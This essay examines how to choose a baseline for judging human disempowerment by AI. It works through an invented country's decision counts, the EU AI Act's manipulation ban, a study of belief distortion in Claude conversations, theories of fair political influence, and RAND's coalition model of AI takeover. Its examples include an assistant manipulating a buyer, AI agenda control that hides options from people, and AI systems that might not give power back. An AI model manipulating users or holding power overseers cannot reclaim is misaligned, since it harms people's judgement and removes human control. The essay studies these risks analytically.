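Beckers, Chockler and Halpern noted that the European Union's draft AI Act referred to "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times. The Act adopted in 2024 also contains a counterfactual. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, "thereby causing them to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and the decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

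"Otherwise" is ambiguous in the same way as it was for Bales. Suppose a shopping assistant manipulates a man whose heating has failed into buying a €5,000 boiler he can't afford. An honest assistant would have led him to a €900 heater, but without any assistant he would have bought the same boiler from a pushy salesman. The ban would not apply if the comparison is with having no assistant, because he would have bought the boiler anyway, but it could apply if the comparison is with an honest assistant, because he would have bought the heater instead.

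The mention of an informed decision seems to favour comparing the system with an honest assistant, since the salesman would not have left the man well informed either. On that reading, the baseline is the choice he would have made with his judgement intact, which depends partly on a norm for how people should decide. This baseline also applies to one decision at a time. The ban does not cover a system that impairs someone's judgement without changing what they decide, however often it does so.

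Mrinank Sharma and colleagues use a related standard in *Who's in Charge*, their study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, but they don't require the decision to change. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This standard doesn't compare the person's situation with an earlier date or a world without AI. A millionaire whose advisers deceive her can count as disempowered, while a prisoner can avoid disempowerment in this sense. In one of their examples, someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI system to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't express her position, she is disempowered to that extent, even though she could have written her own.

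Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger one rated three risks in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe: that the conversation might distort the user's beliefs, that the user was handing moral judgements to Claude, and that the user was handing over decisions or actions that depend on their values. The researchers saw only summaries of groups of conversations, not the raw text. They rated the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment because it is rarely clear from a transcript what somebody truly values.

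Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, which would be about 76,000 a day for an assistant with 100 million daily conversations. The other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software.

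Signs that the harm had happened were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have taken actions they regretted or that did not fit their values in 0.018%. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The study found no signs of actual harm to users' value judgements. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people may never notice a distortion or may not return to report it.

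The ratings are uncertain. The larger model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test because there are only four levels. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe", the one that matters most here.

A bigger difficulty is that the definition requires a comparison that the data don't allow. Sharma and colleagues say that a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it moves them towards false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that don't fit their values. We can't tell whether it moved them without knowing what they would have believed otherwise. Suppose a man already thinks his neighbours are spying on him, and Claude agrees. He might have been just as sure without Claude, or a friend might have talked him out of it. The study had no comparison group, but Sharma and colleagues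 recommend randomised trials, which could provide one.

Users' own ratings are no substitute for a baseline. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Conversations with signs of actual harm to people's judgements or actions, often including regret, received a much smaller share. People who had come to believe something false still tended to rate their conversations positively. Moderate and severe potential became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend is hard to interpret because the people who leave ratings may also have changed.

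Using people's authentic values avoids one problem with Oberman's fixed goals. Suppose a law student talks with an assistant about her career, decides she would rather be a nurse, and is still glad five years later. She may have lost a great deal by the goals she started with, but by the standard in *Who's in Charge* she may have found out what she values. However, no one can observe authentic values directly, and she might be equally glad if the assistant had thoroughly manipulated her.

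The study also treats lost skills differently. Under its definition, someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains GPS is not disempowered, because the skill isn't needed to see the world accurately or to act on one's values. By that standard, the driver has lost little by falling to 40% of trips without the assistant, as long as it takes her where she wants to go. If its maker starts routing her past paying advertisers' shops, she can refuse the directions, but she will then find her way only 40% of the time.

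## Comparing with a fair share of influence

Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* quotes a case from Robert Nozick's 1969 article of the same name. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day he says he will not beat the slave the next day if, and only if, the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, because the slave can escape a beating he would otherwise get. But it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the owner has no right to beat him or to own him.

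Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not face beatings at all, so the owner is threatening him. Lyons criticised Nozick for relying on the recipient's preference in this way. The rule also can't settle a dispute between groups over shares of the same total. If each group in the invented country could choose between the present-day and no-AI baselines, owners would choose the 50 decisions they would have had without AI, and the other two groups would choose their 2026 figures of 40 and 30. Those choices add up to 120 decisions, but there are only 100.

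A fair-share baseline applies the moral comparison to influence, so it can be a level that people have never had.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer took Nozick's problem further. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a university handout on his work, lists three tests for setting the baseline: what would happen if the person making the proposal stayed out of it, what the recipient has a right to, and how the recipient experiences the proposal. Suppose someone offers to rescue a drowning man for $10,000. By the first test this is an offer, because the man would drown without the rescuer. By the second it is a threat if the rescuer has a duty to save him for nothing, because the man would be worse off than he has a right to be. Wertheimer thought that in a similar case there is no single right answer to whether the proposal is an offer or a threat, and that we have to choose a baseline.

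Everyone else in the invented country is in much the same position as the drowning man, who is better off for being rescued but is charged an unfair fee. They settle 25 decisions in 2046, compared with 15 if there were no AI and 75 if every adult had an equal share of influence. A minister who says that AI raised the number from 15 to 25 is right, but leaves out that they are still 50 short of an equal share. The test of experience gives different results for different people, because a 60-year-old remembers when the group settled 30 decisions and a 20-year-old doesn't.

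### Equal shares

The simplest theory of fairness gives each adult the same influence, so that a group's share of decisions matches its share of the population.

| Group | Fair share | Held in 2026 | Gap in 2026 | Held in 2046 | Gap in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 5 | 30 | +25 | 40 | +35 |
| Skilled employees | 20 | 40 | +20 | 20 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 75 | 30 | −45 | 25 | −50 |
| All people together | 100 | 100 | 0 | 85 | −15 |

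Only the "everyone else" group is disempowered in 2046, and it was already 45 decisions short of its fair share in 2026. Skilled employees lost half their influence over those twenty years, but they started with twice their fair share. In 2046 they have exactly their fair share, and owners have eight times theirs.

An equal share of influence is different from an equal vote. Everyone else makes up 75% of adults, so if they all voted the same way, they would settle all 100 decisions under majority rule. Their fair share is 75 only if a group should settle decisions in proportion to its size, which is closer to taking turns than to majority rule.

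### Shares by stake

Equal shares don't reflect that a decision can matter much more to some people than to others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the options differ in their effect on how well that person's life goes, not just on their income. Feeling strongly about a decision doesn't increase a person's stake in it. Equal votes are a special case of this principle, suitable for national elections because citizens' stakes in them are roughly equal. The principle also explains why a town decides on its own parks, and why nobody else gets a vote on what you believe.

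Suppose 100 people vote on whether to open a quarry. It would benefit 60 of them by 1 unit each and harm the 40 who live beside it by 3 units each. Under majority rule the quarry wins by 60 votes to 40, although it would do 120 units of harm and 60 of good. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, the quarry loses by 120 to 60.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this result. In a vote between options x and y, they give person i the weight

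weight of i = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

where Iᵢ(x) measures how well option x serves that person's interests. The function f can make a gain to someone badly off count for more than the same gain to someone comfortable. If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests better, the winner is always the option with the higher total of f(I) across all voters. This is because the winning side's weights add up to more than the losing side's, and the difference between them is exactly the difference between the two totals. It also prevents majorities from going in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, since totals can't do that.

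A vote is still necessary, because the weights measure how much a decision matters to someone but not which option they favour. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also say that stakes have to be measured separately for each pair of options. A single figure for a group's stake in all the country's decisions is therefore at best a rough average.

Suppose that skilled employees each have twice as much at stake as other adults, because many decisions in 2046 are about the use of AI in their professions. They are 20% of adults, so their figure doubles to 40, and the total becomes 5 + 40 + 75 = 120. Each group's fair share is its figure divided by 120.

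| Group | Held in 2046 | Fair share if skilled employees have double stakes | Gap | Fair share if everyone else has double stakes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 40 | 4.2 | +35.8 | 2.9 | +37.1 |
| Skilled employees | 20 | 33.3 | −13.3 | 11.4 | +8.6 |
| Everyone else | 25 | 62.5 | −37.5 | 85.7 | −60.7 |
| All people together | 85 | 100 | −15 | 100 | −15 |

Skilled employees are now disempowered too. They had exactly their fair share of influence when stakes were equal, so any rise in their stakes above the average leaves them with less than their fair share.

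The last two columns double everyone else's stakes instead. A reader might favour this if everyone else is poorer, so that a bad tax law or a closed clinic does them more harm. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view allows this, because they think stakes can be measured only by using a theory of justice, which may give priority to the worst off. They admit that giving the poor more power may sound odd, but point out that voting systems once excluded people without property, partly on the grounds that only taxpayers had a stake in politics. They don't say whether weighting votes by poverty would be a good remedy in an unequal society.

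### Where influence comes from

Both calculations assume that fairness concerns influence rather than what Dworkin calls impact, the difference a person's own vote can make. Every adult in the invented country has one vote in 2026 and one in 2046, so their impact is equal and, by that standard, no group has a complaint against another. Dworkin thought equal impact demanded too little, because two citizens who can both vote have equal impact even if the government censors the opinions of only one of them.

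Dworkin also rejected equal influence as an ideal. Citizens and officials could have equal influence if every representative voted exactly as most constituents wished. But on a question such as capital punishment, where the number of people in favour doesn't show who is right, he preferred officials who lead.

Equal influence between private citizens looks more attractive, because it seems to explain what is wrong with a Rockefeller's hold on politics. Dworkin instead argues that it is unjust for anyone to be that rich, and that the resulting political influence is especially bad because the rich can use it to protect their other advantages. The two views differ about a society where wealth is fairly shared but some people still have more influence because they spent more of their money on campaigns, studied harder, or led lives that made others trust them. Anyone who holds that influence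 itself should be equal has to consider this a defect and try to correct it. Dworkin saw no defect, and thought that citizens who held back to stay within an equal limit would be performing "a pointless minuet of deference" instead of arguing for what they believed.

According to Li (2022), Dworkin later argued in *Sovereign Virtue* that once a society distributes resources fairly, equality gives nobody a further claim to equal political power. Li disagrees and argues that theories of equal distribution should also endorse equal votes.

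If Dworkin is right, we should judge owners' influence by how they came to settle 40 decisions, and 5, 20 and 75 are the wrong baselines. An analyst would have to estimate how many decisions owners would have settled if wealth had been fairly shared. If the estimate were 12, owners would have settled 28 more than their fair share. This counterfactual is harder to estimate than the world without AI, because a country that shared its wealth fairly might have no group resembling the owners.

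Brighouse and Fleurbaey also sort influence by its source. They accept unequal influence from political skill or from giving good reasons, because people who have thought about a reason and accepted it are voting on their own judgement. They reject unequal influence from charisma or reputation, which Dworkin would tolerate. If an AI assistant changed millions of votes by persuading people with sound arguments, Brighouse and Fleurbaey could treat the votes as the citizens' own, but not if it had won people over with charm. They concede that they have no way of measuring the difference.

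### Consent

A fair share of influence is what people are entitled to, but they sometimes choose to hold less. In Amy Allen's example, basketball players agreed to let their coach decide who plays where, so his power over them is legitimate.

Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he discusses two possible standards that Allen mentions. Under the first, power over someone is domination unless it is exercised for their benefit. Under the second, it isn't domination if they in fact benefit, whatever its purpose. An AI system that hires people on good wages purely to pursue its own goal dominates them by the first standard but not by the second. Bales prefers the first, though he would weigh the harm of domination against whatever the workers gain.

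Consent matters less to the invented country's figures than one might expect. If citizens let AI systems settle 15 decisions but can take them back at any time, the outcomes still depend on what citizens want. Under the scenario's test, citizens still settle those decisions, so there is no gap for consent to excuse. A gap appears only when citizens can't reverse the transfer. Suppose a large majority voted in 2026 to hand over 15 decisions permanently. Nobody under 38 in 2046 would have been old enough to vote on the transfer, and the others may have changed their minds.

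Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that very unequal power is justified even when people who regret joining a group can leave it, as a basketball player can leave a team. They call it naive to defend authoritarian management by saying that employees can resign, because employees usually lose a great deal by resigning, and they point out that poverty pushes people into bad jobs in the first place. Leaving a country is harder still, and someone who emigrated to escape its AI systems would probably find others in the new country.

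Consent also has to be free, so the slave owner's proposal is relevant here too. Suppose a firm's AI systems run the country's hospitals. In 2040 the firm tells parliament that it will renew the contract only if its systems get permanent control of hospital budgets, and parliament agrees. If contracts normally expire and suppliers normally leave, the firm's proposal was an offer. If the firm had a duty not to abandon patients, the proposal was a threat, and consent given under such a threat is usually invalid. Kiener also describes David Zimmerman's view that an offer can coerce if the person making it keeps the other person from a better position, as when someone offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere. The proposal would be coercive in this way if the firm had bought up every rival supplier to leave parliament no other choice.

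Consent can justify a departure from a fair share. But to judge whether parliament's consent was valid, we first need to know what it was entitled to expect from the firm, and that requires some theory of fairness.

### Are AI systems owed a share?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that anyone with a stake in a decision should have some power over it. Those who can't represent themselves, such as young children and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, should have trustees to hold their share. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say animals could also be counted among those who lack competence. They don't discuss AI systems, but by their principle an AI system would have a claim to a share only if it had interests, that is, if events could go better or worse for it.

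John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject the idea because knowing more gives nobody the right to represent other people's interests. They think experts should get their way by convincing voters. By this reasoning, an AI system that understands tax law better than any minister could advise on it, but its knowledge would not entitle it to make any decisions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow a possible exception for cases where everyone wants the same thing and people differ only in how much they know about achieving it.

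Now suppose that by 2046 some AI systems do have interests, and that their combined stakes are a quarter as large as those of all adults. For every 100 units of stake that adults have, AI systems have 25, so AI systems are entitled to 25/125 of decisions, or 20 of every 100. People are entitled to the other 80, divided equally among them.

| Party | Fair share | Held in 2046 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
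| Owners | 4 | 40 | +36 |
| Skilled employees | 16 | 20 | +4 |
| Everyone else | 60 | 25 | −35 |
| All people together | 80 | 85 | +5 |
| AI systems | 20 | 15 | −5 |

Humanity is no longer disempowered, since people make 5 more decisions than their fair share. But people other than the owners still make 35 fewer than theirs. Giving AI systems the share they are entitled to would not help these people, because the owners make most of those 35 decisions.

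This version of the baseline is open to abuse. Bales notes that it is unclear how to count AI systems, since one system might run as many copies. If each copy had its own stake, twice as many copies would raise the systems' fair share from 20 decisions to 33 and lower people's share to 67. A firm could then reduce what citizens are entitled to by renting more computers. Even without extra copies, the AI systems' claim makes everyone else's position appear to improve over the last twenty years. They were 45 decisions short of their fair share in 2026, when no AI system had a claim, and are 35 short in 2046, although they settle 5 fewer decisions.

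In a footnote, Bales imagines people and AI systems sharing a civilisation that the AI systems mostly control. He says this might be just once such a society exists, if the AI systems have moral status and their greater influence reflects their numbers. But it doesn't follow that people should consider it desirable beforehand, when they are deciding whether to create those systems.

Suppose a couple with four children plan to leave each of them a quarter of the farm. If they have a fifth child, each child is entitled to a fifth, and the older four can't complain that the baby is taking what is theirs. But an unborn child has no right to be born, and the couple may decide against another baby partly for the sake of the children they have. In the same way, a citizen of the invented country could oppose creating AI systems with interests in 2026 and accept in 2046 that the existing ones are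 entitled to 20 decisions. A fair-share baseline calculated only in 2046 would not reflect her objection, because by then people's share would already have fallen from 100 decisions to 80.

Her opponents could answer that an AI civilisation might be so valuable that people ought to create it even if they end up with less influence. Bales lists this among the open questions, asking whether the systems would build something morally desirable and whether morality requires people to devote vast resources to such a project if they can.

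### Disagreement about fairness

One objection to a fair-share baseline is that people will never agree on what is fair, so the baseline replaces a dispute about influence with a worse one. Even philosophers who agree that everyone affected by a decision should have a say disagree about how much influence each person should have. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting votes and defend their own criterion.

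But people can disagree about fairness and still agree about a particular case. Everyone else falls short of their fair share under all the theories worked out above, and only an extreme theory would avoid that result. If owners and skilled employees have equal stakes per head, everyone else's fair share drops to the 25 decisions they settle only if each of them has one-ninth as much at stake as an owner or skilled employee. If all adults have equal stakes, it drops to 25 only if AI systems are entitled to two thirds of all decisions. Few people would defend either claim, so the dispute is about skilled employees and humanity as a whole. Skilled employees are above or below their share depending on whose stakes are larger, and humanity is above its share only if AI systems are entitled to more than the 15 decisions they settle.

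This agreement holds only among theories that divide influence by head or by stake. Dworkin's theory doesn't, and some theories depart further from that approach. Brighouse and Fleurbaey quote Richard Arneson, who defends a purely instrumental account of democracy and says that rights to power over others are "rights to serve as steward" for the people affected. If power should go to whoever would use it best, no group has a fair share in advance, and AI systems might be entitled to all 100 decisions if they governed well enough. Someone who accepts this view has little use for a fair-share baseline, but would also have to reject democracy wherever it produced worse decisions.

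### People who have lost nothing

The other objection is that disempowerment means losing power, but a fair-share baseline can count people as disempowered when they have lost none. Everyone else was 45 decisions short of a fair share in 2026 and may never have had one. The baseline can also miss real losses. Skilled employees went from 40 decisions to 20, but equal shares would not count them as disempowered.

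Judged against a fair share, people can be disempowered without having lost influence, although the word suggests a loss. A nurse can likewise be underpaid without ever having had a pay cut. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, and a critic in 1970 would have been right to say that they had been kept from power, even though they had never had the vote. The same would be true of ordinary Americans if the disputed evidence that they have little influence over policy proved sound.

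The objection is much stronger when someone uses a fair share to blame AI. Suppose a campaigner says that AI has left everyone else 50 decisions short. To find out how much of the shortfall arose between 2026 and 2046, we have to subtract the earlier gap:

(25 − 75) − (30 − 75) = 25 − 30 = −5

As long as people are entitled to the same share at both dates, the fair share of 75, or any other figure, cancels out and leaves the present-day comparison. A fair-share baseline can show that a group has too little influence, but not how much the group has lost or why.

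Kiener reports a related complaint, that moral baselines make the concept of coercion circular. If a proposal is coercive only when it is wrong, we can't explain why it is wrong by saying that it is coercive. Similarly, if "disempowered" means having less influence than justice requires, then "this is unjust because it disempowers people" gives no reason. The campaigner can avoid this circularity by arguing for the 75 directly, for example by saying that adults deserve equal respect, and then pointing out that everyone else has 25.

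## Setting a minimum level instead of a comparison

A minimum level works like a poverty line, which doesn't depend on what a family used to earn or what it deserves. An analyst needs to know only how much influence people have and what the minimum is.

Some descriptions of disempowerment already use a minimum level. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which is a condition rather than a change. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, instead counts any case in which humans "lose causal influence" over decisions. Someone born in 2046 into a country run entirely by machines would fit the first description from birth without having lost any influence. A newspaper owner who could once bring down governments, and can now bring down only individual ministers, has lost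 influence but is nowhere near fitting the first description.

A minimum level also avoids an objection to describing disempowerment as a loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports the argument that people never had control and so cannot lose it. Even if that is true, people may still have less control than the minimum.

Parfit's problem about future people also causes less trouble for a minimum level, because people alive in 2126 can be below it even if they would never have existed without AI. Unruh (2024) discusses a similar approach to harm, a threshold concept on which people suffer harm when they are badly off relative to some absolute level. This would explain how a policy can harm people who owe their existence to it. The idea is contested, and Gosseries, whose work Unruh examines, rejects it.

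### A line at half

Suppose the invented country's constitution requires that people together settle at least half of all collective decisions. In 2046 they settle 85 of every 100. The gap is 85 − 50 = +35, so no one is disempowered.

The country would still comply with the rule if owners settled all 85. It would comply even if owners settled 50 and AI systems the other 50, leaving 95% of adults with no influence. To protect groups of people from each other, the constitution would have to divide the 50 among them, for example in proportion to their size.

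| Group | Minimum | Held in 2046 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 2.5 | 40 | +37.5 |
| Skilled employees | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Everyone else | 37.5 | 25 | −12.5 |
| All people together | 50 | 85 | +35 |

Everyone else is now disempowered, and was already 7.5 decisions short of the minimum in 2026. But each group's minimum is half its equal share, so this version relies on a theory of fairness.

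### RAND's model of coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), two researchers at RAND, propose minimums of a different kind in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, which concern who has to agree before a decision passes. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement settles a choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end this power.

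In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members who agree can settle a vote, and there are ten such trios. Four members who agree can also settle it, but they are not a minimal coalition because three would be enough.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. Now suppose the committee's seats pass to AI systems one at a time. The minimal coalitions change as follows:

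| Seats held by AI systems | Trios of people only | Mixed trios | Trios of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A minimal coalition always has three members, so its size doesn't reflect the change as AI systems take seats. Its composition changes with each seat they take, and the third seat matters most. With two AI members, the three people can still pass anything they agree on. With three, the AI members can pass anything they agree on without a person's vote, and the people need at least one AI vote to pass anything.

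These figures show who could form a majority, but not how the members vote. If all five members vote independently and at random, each person's vote decides the outcome whenever the other four split evenly, which happens 6 times in 16, whether there are three AI members or none. If the three AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, the two people never decide anything, although nine of the ten trios still include a person. If the AI members vote as a minister instructs, the minister has the influence, by the scenario's test.

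#### Three ways to lose a committee

The transfer of seats is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power and so change who makes up the decisive groups. Another route is human disenfranchisement, which they use, unlike Bales, to mean only that fewer people have decision-making roles. If the committee shrank from five people to three because software took over the other members' work, two people would be enough to settle a vote. The size metric would capture this change even though no AI system had gained a vote.

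The remaining route is agenda control, in which AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. Suppose 40 firms bid to build a bridge, an AI system produces a shortlist of three, and five people vote on the shortlist. Every minimal coalition on the committee is still entirely human. But if the system would have dropped a particular bid whatever the members wanted, they had no influence over that part of the decision. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the mechanisms, since people don't know about the options the system left out. One way to make it visible would be to treat the shortlist as a separate decision and ask who could have changed it.

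Boudreaux also suggests watching how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide and how broad the systems' authority is. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If officials reject 2% of recommendations, the recommendations may be good or the officials may have stopped reading them. Someone could test this by inserting bad recommendations and counting how many the officials catch.

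#### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state of this erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The committee would reach it under a rule that passed a proposal if and only if all three AI members agreed, and the two people's votes would then never affect the outcome.

However, having only one minimal coalition is not enough to identify the problem. A jury that must be unanimous also has just one, all twelve jurors, and each of them can prevent a verdict. A human dictatorship has just one too, the dictator alone, with no AI involved. The size and composition of the coalition distinguish these cases, so a monitor needs all three metrics.

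In the interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to leave the end state. The AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many decision-making structures would be costly and complicated. Only the first follows from the coalitions themselves. People could lose those skills while still holding all five seats on a committee. Conversely, five AI members might be easy to replace if parliament could dismiss them and their human predecessors were still on staff.

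#### Human participation

For high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions. The minimum should depend on what legitimacy and reversibility require in each area.

In the committee with three AI members, requiring every decisive coalition to include at least one person would exclude only the coalition of the three AI systems. The systems would then need just one of the two people to agree, which is a weak safeguard if one of those people approves everything. Requiring both people to agree would give each of them a veto.

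But a veto only lets people block decisions. They still couldn't pass a motion to take back a seat without an AI vote. To do that, they would need three seats, or an outside body that could replace the committee's members. A veto might be enough to make the committee's decisions legitimate, but reversibility requires that people can act without the AI systems' consent.

### Low influence and permanent loss

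*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* separates how little influence people have from whether they can regain it. The score from 0 to 1, here called H, describes people's effective influence at one time. A second quantity, Q, is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of meaningful influence, given that some specified hazardous process occurs:

Q = P(no permanent loss | hazardous process)

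Suppose two countries have handed most of their ministries' work to AI systems, and both now have an H of 0.4. One kept its experienced officials and a law that lets parliament withdraw the systems, and its Q is 0.9. The other dismissed its officials and let the law lapse, and its Q is 0.3. A minimum of 0.5 for H would put both countries below the line but would not show the difference in Q, which a citizen would most want to know. Chin and colleagues report that Stix and colleagues also suggest judging loss of control on two axes, severity and persistence.

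Q is easy to misread because it is conditional on such a handover starting. If a third country also has a Q of 0.3 but only a 10% chance of starting one, its chance of permanent loss by this route is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. A low Q also doesn't show that the loss has already happened. If the second country still has an H of 0.4 in 2060, its analysts should report only that figure, because a failure to recover by some date doesn't show that the loss is permanent. To call it permanent, they would have to explain why every realistic way to recover will remain unavailable.

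*The enrichment paradox* (2026) tries to find such a point by modelling how people lose skills. In the model, human capability drops abruptly instead of declining steadily once AI capability passes a critical level, and removing the AI does not simply reverse the decline. The model also predicts that perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run, so the paper argues for "fire drills" in which people practise working without it. Oberman's example of the driver makes this plausible, since someone whose assistant never fails has no occasion to practise finding her own way.

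A point of no return would be a much better basis for a minimum level than a round number like 50%. But the critical level in the model is a level of AI capability, and a country would still have to work out how much human influence that corresponds to. The answer could differ between tax collection and air defence. The model's predictions would also need testing, and a country can't safely test a point of no return on itself.

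### Losses above the line

A minimum does not measure changes above it. People in the invented country lose 15 decisions in twenty years, or 0.75 a year. At that pace they will reach the constitutional minimum of 50 in 2092, when a child born in 2026 will be 66. Until then, the country will officially have no disempowerment, and firms could defend every transfer of decisions by pointing out that people still make more than half.

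The line also exaggerates small changes near it. With a line at 50, a fall from 51 to 49 makes a whole population disempowered, while a fall from 100 to 51 doesn't. A defender can reply that all legal limits work like this, and that a speed limit is useful even though driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 49. This reply is fair if the line marks a real danger, such as a point of no return, but weaker if the line is arbitrary.

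If the minimum of 50 does mark a point of no return, a warning at 50 comes too late. If the country needed 20 years to train enough officials to take decisions back, people would lose another 15 decisions in that time, so the warning would have to come at 65 to stop the decline at 50. If they were losing two decisions a year, it would have to come at 90. An analyst can tell whether people are below a minimum without knowing the history, but needs the history to estimate how soon they will fall below it. Boudreaux accepts this, since he says in the interview that the trajectory matters most.

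Another weakness of a single minimum level is that it ignores differences between kinds of influence. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that control always depends on who has it and at what level, so people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A town might let an AI system set its bus timetables but keep control of the transport budget. It would be worse for the town to set the timetables and the AI system to control the budget, but if each decision counts equally, a town that settles every timetable and none of the budgets could easily meet a minimum of one half. In the invented country, the 85 decisions that people settle might all be about parks and bridges, while the 15 that AI systems settle include how ministries choose those systems.

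### Where the number comes from

The scenario doesn't explain why the minimum should be 50. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* offers no universal threshold, and says that judging which forms of influence matter, and whose interests count, is partly normative.

One argument for half is that people should settle more decisions than machines do. This compares people with AI systems, and it is hard to see why the same ratio should apply to spam filters and nuclear weapons. A minimum could instead require as much influence as people had at some earlier time, or a fixed fraction of it, but that is the present-day baseline again. Philosophers who write about what the living owe to later generations face the same choice. *Intergenerational Justice* (Meyer 2008) discusses ways to specify a threshold, including one based on egalitarian considerations, which again compares people with each other. Even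 the World Bank's international poverty line, which looks absolute, comes from the national poverty lines of poor countries.

Someone can defend a minimum based on needs without referring to 2026, a world without AI or anyone's share. Perhaps people need enough influence to secure food and physical safety, and to remove a government that fails to provide them. But this minimum can't be stated as a number of decisions, because it matters which decisions people control. People might be safe making 10 decisions out of 100 if those 10 included control of the army and the power to call elections, and unsafe making 85 if those 85 didn't.

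Hendlin (2014), in *The Threshold Problem in Intergenerational Justice*, adds that people who set fixed thresholds overestimate how well they can predict the future of societies and ecosystems. A constitution written in 2026 might protect human control over the army and elections but omit something that matters as much by 2046, such as the system that verifies everyone's identity. The country could revise the list as it learned more, but people who had become used to less influence might lower its standards, just as the monitoring office kept resetting its baseline.

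The best-supported minimum is therefore the influence people need to regain influence, because it is justified by what happens if they fall below it. It still leaves open how much they must be able to regain. Suppose people in the invented country fall to settling 40 decisions and can get back to 60 but no further. Someone who wants them to settle at least half will say they can recover, while someone who compares them with 2026, when they settled all 100, will say they have permanently lost 40.

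## Why the verdicts differ and which baseline suits which purpose

The four baselines and the minimum of 50 all start from the same figures for 2046, but each identifies different people as disempowered.

| Standard | Owners | Skilled employees | Everyone else | All people together | Groups disempowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present day (2026) | +10 | −20 | −5 | −15 | Skilled employees, everyone else |
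| Trend from 2006 | 0 | −26 | +11 | −15 | Skilled employees |
| No AI | −10 | −15 | +10 | −15 | Owners, skilled employees |
| Equal shares | +35 | 0 | −50 | −15 | Everyone else |
| Minimum of 50 for all people | – | – | – | +35 | No one |

Each group appears in the last column at least once, and no group falls short by all four baselines. The baselines agree only about people as a whole, who are 15 decisions short by every baseline. They agree because people settled all 100 decisions in 2026, would have kept doing so on the trend line or without AI, and are entitled to all 100 if AI systems have no claim to a share.

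### How the gaps fit together

The change since 2026 is the sum of the effect of AI and the change that would have come anyway:

actual 2046 − actual 2026 = (actual 2046 − 2046 without AI) + (2046 without AI − actual 2026)

The level without AI cancels out, so the equation holds whatever that level is.

| Group | Change since 2026 | Effect of AI | Change that would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
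| Owners | +10 | −10 | +20 |
| Skilled employees | −20 | −15 | −5 |
| Everyone else | −5 | +10 | −15 |
| All people together | −15 | −15 | 0 |

AI helped everyone else, but the owners' growing power hurt them more, and the owners gained in spite of AI. Someone who saw only the first column of figures would probably make the mistake of blaming AI for everyone else's loss and crediting it with the owners' gain.

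The split describes one history and might not hold in another. AI assistants added 10 decisions for non-owners in a country where they were about to lose half of their influence to owners. In a country where owners weren't gaining power, the same assistants might have added only 2 or 3.

The gap from a fair share also splits in two, into the change since 2026 and the gap that already existed:

actual 2046 − fair share = (actual 2046 − actual 2026) + (actual 2026 − fair share)

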